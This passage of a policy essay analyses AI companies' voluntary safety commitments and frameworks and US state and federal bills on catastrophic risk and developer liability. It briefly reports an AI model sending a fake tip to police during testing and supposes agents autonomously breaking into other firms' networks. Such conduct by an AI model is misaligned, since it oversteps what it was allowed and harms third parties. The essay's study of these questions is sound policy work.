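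In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the governments' examples of severe risks were models that help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The companies reaffirmed most of the White House practices, including labels for AI-generated pictures and recordings. But societal risks now appeared only as a research topic, and the text did not mention discrimination, misleading claims to consumers or injuries to users.

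Over ten months, the tests that companies promised governments narrowed from a list that included bias to one about catastrophes. This change is the best support in these documents for the third claim.

The companies' own frameworks are about as narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of them for SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, typically weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

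OpenAI and Meta published criteria for deciding which risks their frameworks cover. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Housing discrimination would not qualify, because it is not new and a court can order compensation. The criteria therefore leave much of the harm that courts can remedy to the courts. This is sensible if courts provide those remedies, but it works less well for a teenager's suicide, which no court can remedy. OpenAI's framework still excludes such a death, because it reserves "severe" for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

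A harm that is missing from a framework may appear in another company document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts. Developers work on ordinary harms, but they have not made governments the same kind of formal promise about them.

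### How well companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments by 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards to outsiders who found flaws, and looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

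The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company had described what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Eleven companies showed no evidence of protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft of weights mainly worries people concerned about catastrophic misuse, so companies were evidently neglecting promises about catastrophic risks as well as those about present harms.

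The study is less informative about those harms. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed they had red-teamed every area on the White House list, but the scores don't show whether the others skipped bias or bioweapons. Only Google and Inflection showed they had given real resources or authority to the teams that deal with abuse of their products. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. One commitment mentions discrimination in its title, but none of the four questions that Wang and colleagues drew from it mentions discrimination.

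The scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say how could score low. The scores can also overstate what a company has done, since some companies got full marks for labelling AI pictures and recordings because they made no models that produce them. The study doesn't show whether a company did something because of its promise or would have done it anyway.

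Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

This is a deliberately demanding standard for a young industry, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The criticism of the wording is harder to dismiss, because companies often wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development, and none defined in measurable terms how much risk it would accept. Six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral, had not published a framework.

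The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison of how companies handle present and future harms. The institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. Seven companies got a better grade for "Current Harms" than for "Existential Safety", and the other two, xAI and Mistral, failed both. Anthropic, for example, got a B− for current harms and a D+ for existential safety. If companies were concentrating on extinction at the expense of present harms, one would expect their grades to be better for existential safety.

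But the reviewers may have marked existential safety more harshly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Current harms is also a broad category, and the reviewers' main new worry about it was military use, which has little to do with a tenant's rights.

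### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework, and its main promise was unusually firm. The summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this with a weaker policy. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It calls the goals in its new safety roadmaps "not hard commitments but rather public goals". In exchange, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models and said it aimed to have outsiders review them.

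Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

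Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave two further reasons. One was that tests had become hard to interpret. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The other reason was that governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness.

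Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. This is a fair point about the text, but it also shows how little a voluntary promise binds the company that makes it. In April Anthropic added a note that it remained free to pause. By the summer OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute.

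Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, raised a different objection in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She argued that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests, to show that it was "open for business".

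Khlaaf is right about what the policy covers. Her claim about motive has the same problem as Altman's reversal on licensing, because a company that used safety promises to keep regulators away would normally retain those promises. Whatever the motive, the revision did not change what the company owes someone its chatbot injures.

The AI Now Institute does not object in principle to testing for catastrophic misuse. In October 2025, NBC News reported that people could get around ChatGPT's safeguards to obtain weapons instructions. Sarah Myers West, who had been suspicious of licensing in 2023, responded by calling for "robust pre-deployment testing", according to the institute.

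### Outside assessors and a limit on capability

In the autumn of 2026, two companies let outsiders look more closely at their work. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners regulators station inside banks. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

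OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Both arrangements address a serious weakness of the earlier promises by making it harder for a company to hide bad results. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their strength, because a bank cannot send its examiners home and they work for an authority that can punish it. None of the four organisations specialises in housing, credit or employment, so a company could have excellent assessors without anyone checking whether its model ranks job applicants fairly.

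A published report could still matter in court. If an assessor warned a company about a danger to users and the company released the model anyway, an injured user's lawyer would want that report. The lawyer might also obtain the redacted parts, because judges can order a company to hand over confidential documents and restrict who sees them.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity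 of four.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to cooperate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

Of these voluntary schemes, the OpenAI proposal fits the third claim best. It concerns only future systems, and a model's perplexity doesn't measure whether it misleads customers or treats tenants fairly. But Altman and Brockman were not reported to have asked for protection from lawsuits in return, and people harmed by current products could still sue if companies slowed down.

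### The privacy precedent

Two months after the first White House commitments, Levine (2023), in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*, told an advertising industry conference about the FTC's earlier experience of what can happen when a government relies on an industry's promises.

In 2000 the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for an online privacy law. Less than eighteen months later the agency dropped the request, citing the progress of self-regulation, and concentrated on making websites publish and follow privacy policies. By 2012 it was asking for legislation again. Congress had still not passed any when Levine spoke, and he called the earlier choices "grave mistakes". He also noted that the industry's efforts to regulate itself had sped up when the FTC called for a law and collapsed once it stopped.

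This looks much like the displacement that critics of AI companies fear, though no one had raised the risk of extinction. The parallel is imperfect because the presidency had changed parties between the two decisions, so the agency might have dropped its request even if the industry had promised nothing. The public also lost a possible new law rather than an existing right. The FTC went on suing companies that broke their privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an order from one of those cases.

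Levine thought self-regulation could work if it had clear policy objectives, an independent body to write and enforce the rules, and, most importantly, a clear legal framework with an outside enforcer. His example was his host, the National Advertising Division, which hears complaints about misleading adverts. It has a simple objective, truthful advertising, and the FTC acts as the outside enforcer. Competitors also have a reason to report each other.

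The AI commitments do badly on the first condition. Wang and colleagues found it difficult to say what would count as "empowering" a safety team or "advancing privacy". The Seoul commitments are more specific about procedure, but each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

Voluntary commitments used to fail the second condition completely, since nobody monitored the ones made at the White House. The embedded assessors are a real improvement, but they can only report what they find, and they depend on the companies for access.

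The legal framework has changed most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Here, voluntary testing led to binding law instead of preventing it. But the new duties mostly concern catastrophic risk, so they do little to bring the companies' promises about bias or children closer to meeting Levine's third condition.

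Competition also works differently in AI than in advertising, where a company gains by exposing a rival's false claim. AI companies have made some of their safety promises conditional on what their rivals do, so one company can cite another's retreat to justify its own.

### Promises and tests as evidence

A company that breaks a public safety promise risks a deception case under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC's main difficulty is showing that the promise was material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision. Parents may well choose a chatbot because its maker says it is safe for teenagers, but a promise to test whether the model can help someone make nerve agents sways very few customers.

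Stelling and colleagues reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. To bring a case, the FTC would have to show that this promise mattered to customers. xAI might also answer that the framework was only a draft at the time, since the final version came out the following month.

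The FTC is not known to have brought a case over a broken White House or Seoul commitment, but it has used the same law against simpler claims about technology. In 2023 WealthPress, which sold investment advice, agreed to pay $1.7 million after the agency challenged its claim that a proprietary algorithm would make customers rich. State officials have since applied similar reasoning to claims about safety. In October 2026 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The reported allegation concerns the product's safety for its users rather than a failure to follow a safety framework.

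The threat of a deception case can also give companies a reason to promise less. A regulator can check a company's conduct against a pledge not to deploy a dangerous model much more easily than against a "public goal". Anthropic did not give legal risk as a reason for changing its policy, and nothing suggests that it was one, although any company lawyer would prefer the new wording.

A company's own test results can also be used against it, as evidence that it could have foreseen the harm. Lawyers already use other internal records this way. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that the company had rushed its safety testing. But the flags came from monitoring a product in use, not from a test that OpenAI had promised a government.

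The frameworks' narrow scope can also limit the evidence available to plaintiffs. A test for bioweapons creates no record of what a company knew about suicidal users or biased rankings. If a company spends its testing budget on catastrophes and tests less for ordinary harms, people who suffer those harms will have less evidence to use against it. Existential-risk framing could plausibly reduce liability this way without any change in the law, but nobody has shown that it leads companies to run fewer tests for ordinary harms.

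A company can also use its voluntary commitments in its own defence. It can tell a jury that it followed its industry's best practices, and juries often find this persuasive. But this is not a complete defence in ordinary negligence law. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs didn't carry radios for this purpose, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless.

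Voluntary safety work helps a company's defence only if it addresses the kind of injury in the claim, so months of weapons testing would not answer a claim about teenagers in distress. Plaintiffs can use the frameworks too. If one company tests for a danger and a competitor calls the same test impractical, the first company's practice is evidence that the competitor could have done it. A company's breach of its own policy can help to prove negligence but usually doesn't settle the matter, since courts do not want to punish companies for setting themselves high standards. Voluntary compliance would help defendants much more if a legislature gave companies immunity for publishing a framework, as some bills propose.

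## What bills on catastrophic AI risk do to liability

If rules for frontier models replace older duties, we should see it in the text of the bills. Since 2024, American legislators have proposed bills on catastrophic risk that would increase liability, leave it unchanged or reduce it. Those that have become law leave existing claims intact. Two state bills that stalled would have removed some claims, and several federal drafts would override some state law.

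In the table, "catastrophe" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or an AI system acting on its own.

| Bill | Harms covered | Private lawsuits | State consumer and discrimination law | Supporters and opponents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Mass-casualty weapons, $500 million cyberattacks and similar harms | Existing claims stay; the attorney general can seek penalties and damages | Unchanged | For: Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode. Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed, September 2024 |
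| California SB 813 (2025) | Injury and property damage from certified AI | Certified developers get a defence | Discrimination claims unchanged | For: Fathom, a nonprofit | Stalled in the state Senate, 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophe | Existing claims stay; victims get no new one | Unchanged | For: Anthropic, Encode. Against: technology trade groups | In force since January 2026 |
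| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophe | Existing claims stay; victims get no new one | Unchanged | For: AI safety groups. Against: Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Victims must prove intent or recklessness | Unchanged below the threshold | For: OpenAI. Against: Anthropic, Secure AI Project | Never left committee |
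| Illinois SB 3261 (2026) | Catastrophe, and chatbots' harm to children | No shield and no new claim | Unchanged | For: Anthropic | In committee in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Catastrophe | Existing claims stay; victims get no new one | Unchanged | The state House passed it unanimously | Signed, July 2026 |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June 2026) | Catastrophe, broadly defined | General claims probably survive | General laws probably survive; a three-year bar on state laws targeting model development | For: members of both parties. Against: House Democratic Commission on AI | Discussion draft |
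| Senate draft (September 2026) | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | Undecided | Overrides state AI laws; effect on general laws undecided | Negotiators: Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | No published text in September |
| CLAIM Act (October 2026) | Harm by AI agents | Easier to sue developers | No override reported | For: Trahan | Discussion draft |

### Disclosure instead of liability in California and New York

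State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. If a violation led to death, injury or property damage, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalty was $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

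The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but it kept the rights they had. It required developers to write safety plans, and a court could consider the quality of a plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A good plan would have helped a developer's defence but not guaranteed its success.

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored SB 1047, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred and make the bill rely more on liability afterwards. It got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

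In this fight, the people most worried about extinction wanted more liability, and much of the industry did not. Opponents even used a form of the distraction argument. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed the bill, saying it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone was using them for critical decisions or in high-risk settings.

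Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It makes large developers publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, but it contains no general duty of reasonable care and no penalty for the harm itself. New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

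In both states, politicians settled for disclosure after rejecting something stronger. The fourth claim in the deflection argument predicts this kind of exchange, but here the politicians gave up new liability for catastrophes, and Californians kept every legal claim they already had over present harms.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, Newsom signed SB 243, which lets people sue a companion chatbot operator if they are injured because it broke the law's safety rules, including those on suicide. He also signed AB 316, which bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The same legislature passed all three bills in the same session, so it is hard to argue that frontier safety legislation left California unwilling to address ordinary injuries.

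### Certification as a defence

California's SB 813 fits the critics' prediction much better. The 2025 bill, by state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Its early version gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage.

This defence extended to claims over a single death. If a certified company's chatbot had encouraged a teenager to kill himself, the company could have cited its certificate in defending a lawsuit by his parents. Certifiers had to address dangers including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape control, so a company's precautions against catastrophe could have helped it defeat such a claim.

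Supporters had a reasonable case for the exchange. A developer would have had to satisfy an outside body before anyone got hurt, and courts can take years to work out what reasonable care means for a new technology. But developers would have chosen their certifier, and certifiers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. The bill stalled in the state Senate in 2025, so although it is good evidence that someone proposed the bargain critics feared, it doesn't show that any company benefited from it.

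### What Illinois passed

In April 2026 an Illinois Senate subcommittee considered bills on catastrophic risk and present harms at the same hearing. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, reported that one bill would make companies liable if a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information led to physical or financial harm. Another would define AI as a product. Its sponsor, Rachel Ventura, spoke about bias in screening job applicants, tenants and borrowers. She had also introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), which set out rules for suing developers over defective designs and missing warnings.

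Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told the senators that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide. He also raised catastrophic risk, saying that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might help novices build biological weapons.

Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would require large frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents. It covers catastrophes as well as chatbots that behave towards a child in a way that would count, for a human, as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation from a frontier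 developer and up to $50,000 from a chatbot provider.

SB 3261 would penalize developers for breaking the bill's own requirements, such as by failing to follow a plan, and the penalties would go to the state. The family of a child harmed in this way would still have to sue under general law, which the bill neither changes nor limits. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, therefore overstates the bill's effect by saying that developers would be liable under it if their model caused a child such harm. The bill was still in committee in mid-May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

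Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws and that the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 2028, large frontier developers must follow a published framework for catastrophic risk and pay for an independent audit every year. Companies face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

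Legislators passed SB 315, which leaves out the child-safety rules in SB 3261 and a ban on using or deploying a model that would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. This gives the third claim some support, because the bill that passed was narrower and concerned only catastrophes.

The Act's text is unusually clear on the fourth claim. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the Act creates no private right to sue over a violation. But its duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law", and it does not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. Before signing the Act, Pritzker warned against letting a few companies "evade accountability" at the expense of ordinary people, the Daily Herald reported.

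A law on catastrophic AI risk might occasionally help people harmed by AI today. Developers must report some incidents that injure only one person, such as when they lose control of a frontier model and someone gets hurt. These reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but an injured person's lawyer could ask a court to make the company produce them. Illinois courts also generally treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. That rule could help the victims of an AI-assisted attack, but probably not a family whose son died after talking to a chatbot.

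### One death, 100 deaths and $1 billion

Cutinello described SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill would shield a frontier developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at the time of release.

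A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that results from one of two causes. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

If a user killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot and his parents sued the developer for negligence, SB 3444 would not affect their case, because one death is not a critical harm. The bill would not affect Mary Louis's claim against SafeRent either, since a refused tenancy is far below the threshold.

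Suppose an extremist uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and kills 100 people. The victims' families argue that a careful company would have blocked his questions. Ordinary law would require them to prove negligence, but under SB 3444 they would have to prove at least recklessness, which roughly means that the company knew about a serious risk and ignored it.

If each death would bring $5 million in compensation and the families could prove negligence but not recklessness, the developer would owe $495 million for an attack that killed 99 people and injured nobody else. It would owe the families nothing if the attack killed 100.

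The $1 billion case could arise if an AI agent managing a company's computers, without being told to, broke into other firms' networks and destroyed their data, costing ten thousand small businesses $100,000 each. No single business would have suffered a catastrophe, but their losses would add up to $1 billion, and a human who did this would be committing a crime. Each business would therefore have to prove that the developer was at least reckless. They could still sue the company that ran the agent, because the shield protects only developers, but that company might have much less money than the developer.

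If the losses came to $900 million, the businesses could bring ordinary negligence claims against the developer. Some of those claims would fail, because negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss.

The shield therefore applies to catastrophes and does not affect most lawsuits over present harms. A possible exception arises because SB 3444, unlike SB 315 and SB 3261, does not require the deaths and damage to come from a single incident. A developer facing 100 lawsuits over suicides might argue that the deaths together amount to one critical harm, since persuading someone to kill himself can be a crime. The families could answer that each death is a separate harm and that a conversation involves plenty of human intervention. They would probably win, but a single-incident limit in SB 3444 would have prevented the developer's argument.

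The bill also gives developers an easier way to qualify. A company that already has a similar protocol counts as complying if it agrees to let a federal agency evaluate its models, but the bill does not require the models to pass. Of the provisions in these bills, this one comes closest to granting immunity in exchange for voluntary evaluation.

SB 3444's liability shield would have mattered most for disasters whose damages a developer could afford to pay. A $1 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt the company with or without the shield, but a large developer could pay for a $2 billion one, and the bill would have removed much of its financial reason to prevent it.

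An Illinois shield would have had limited reach. Victims of an attack in Indiana, for example, could have asked a court to apply Indiana law, and the shield would have ended if the federal government had adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

Munis reported that OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. She also quoted two legal scholars who disliked it. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law does not usually consider a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give companies near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

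Anthropic said the bill offered a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This exaggerates, since the bill wouldn't protect a company from a claim over one death. Wisor also opposed the bill. According to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), he cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. His group commissioned the poll, which asked about a general exemption and so doesn't show what people think of a narrow one.

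The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the bill's record.

### Pre-emption in the federal drafts

The wording of a federal pre-emption clause matters more than anything in SB 3444, because Congress could displace the laws of all fifty states, while a state shield protects companies from some claims in one state.

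In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and undergo a form of third-party audit, and would bar them from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

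Among state laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most obviously fit this description, so the draft would mainly displace other rules about catastrophic risk. It might also block a state from making AI developers strictly liable for what their models do, as the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would. Negligence, consumer protection and civil rights laws apply to everyone and don't target AI, so on an ordinary reading they would remain in force.

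Companies would probably test that reading in court. Parents who claim that a developer carelessly trained a chatbot to flatter its users are complaining about the development of a model, even though the law they rely on is centuries old. The Supreme Court has decided similar questions both ways. In the 2008 medical device case, the statute barred certain state "requirements", and the Court held that negligence duties were requirements. In a 2002 case about a boat engine without a propeller guard, the statute barred a state "law or regulation", and the Court let the negligence claim go ahead, partly because of a savings clause, a provision listing what a statute leaves alone.

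A clear savings clause for injury, consumer and civil rights law would settle most of this. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has written a model statute that shows how to draft one. The statute would give developers uniform national rules but preserve consumer protection, civil rights, contract and criminal law, and the common law, including negligence.

A March 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn is also fairly protective of claimants, since it would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) suggested that its savings clause might leave considerable room for general state consumer protection law.

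The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At least that group, then, did not welcome pre-emption in return for disclosure.

Senators were working on a tougher plan in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The bill would also override state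 AI laws.

The negotiators had not published any text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the override would leave general law in place or whether victims could sue over a breach of the new duty. If only the government could enforce the duty and the override were broad, injured people could end up worse off than they are now. With a savings clause, the same duty might help them, because they could cite a breach as evidence of negligence.

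The Senate talks also count against the idea that catastrophic risk always pushes present harms off the agenda. Cruz cancelled a committee session on the subject before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

Members of Congress have also tried pre-emption without offering any safety rules in return. In 2025 Cruz and other Republicans sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, arguing mainly that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. President Trump made similar arguments and later, in Executive Order 14365, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Catastrophic risk is at most one of several reasons politicians give for overriding state law, and a fairly recent one.

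### New grounds to sue

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Hawley had suggested something similar at the 2023 hearing.

A year later, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities.

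In October 2026 Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Even developers who had taken reasonable care would be responsible for harm by their agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The owners of the 10,000 businesses in the example might then recover their losses without proving that the developer had been careless, let alone reckless.

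Trahan had co-written the June draft, so she proposed audits with pre-emption and then strict liability within four months. On the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Legislators don't have to choose between testing and liability, although neither plan has become law.

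People who fear losing control of AI have long worried about agents that act on their own, and that worry is now a main reason for proposing stricter liability. The agents in these bills already exist. In October, Stanciuc reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. An incident like this is both a small present harm and a warning about more capable systems, so it is harder to divide bills neatly into those about present harms and those about future ones.

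The Trump administration also praises liability, but as a reason not to add safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). This reverses the deflection argument, because officials are using liability to argue against safety rules.

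Relying on liability is also risky. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reported Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave nobody legally responsible. A government that relies on liability would therefore have good reason to support a bill like Hawley's. But Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

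Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Any bill the current Congress does not pass before it ends in January will have to start again.

### Who asked for immunity

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and backed SB 3444 in 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described this as a shift from mostly opposing restrictive bills to supporting an unusually permissive one. OpenAI said it had also worked with legislators in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for violating them. OpenAI's record is the best evidence in these debates that a company will offer safety reports in exchange for less liability, as West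 and other critics suspected one might.

Through SB 3444, OpenAI tried to shed liability for catastrophes. The bill left nearly all lawsuits over ChatGPT alone, so it would have been an odd way to use fear of extinction to escape them. A company has an obvious reason to want such a shield whether it sincerely expects its models to become dangerous or merely wants to reassure its investors.

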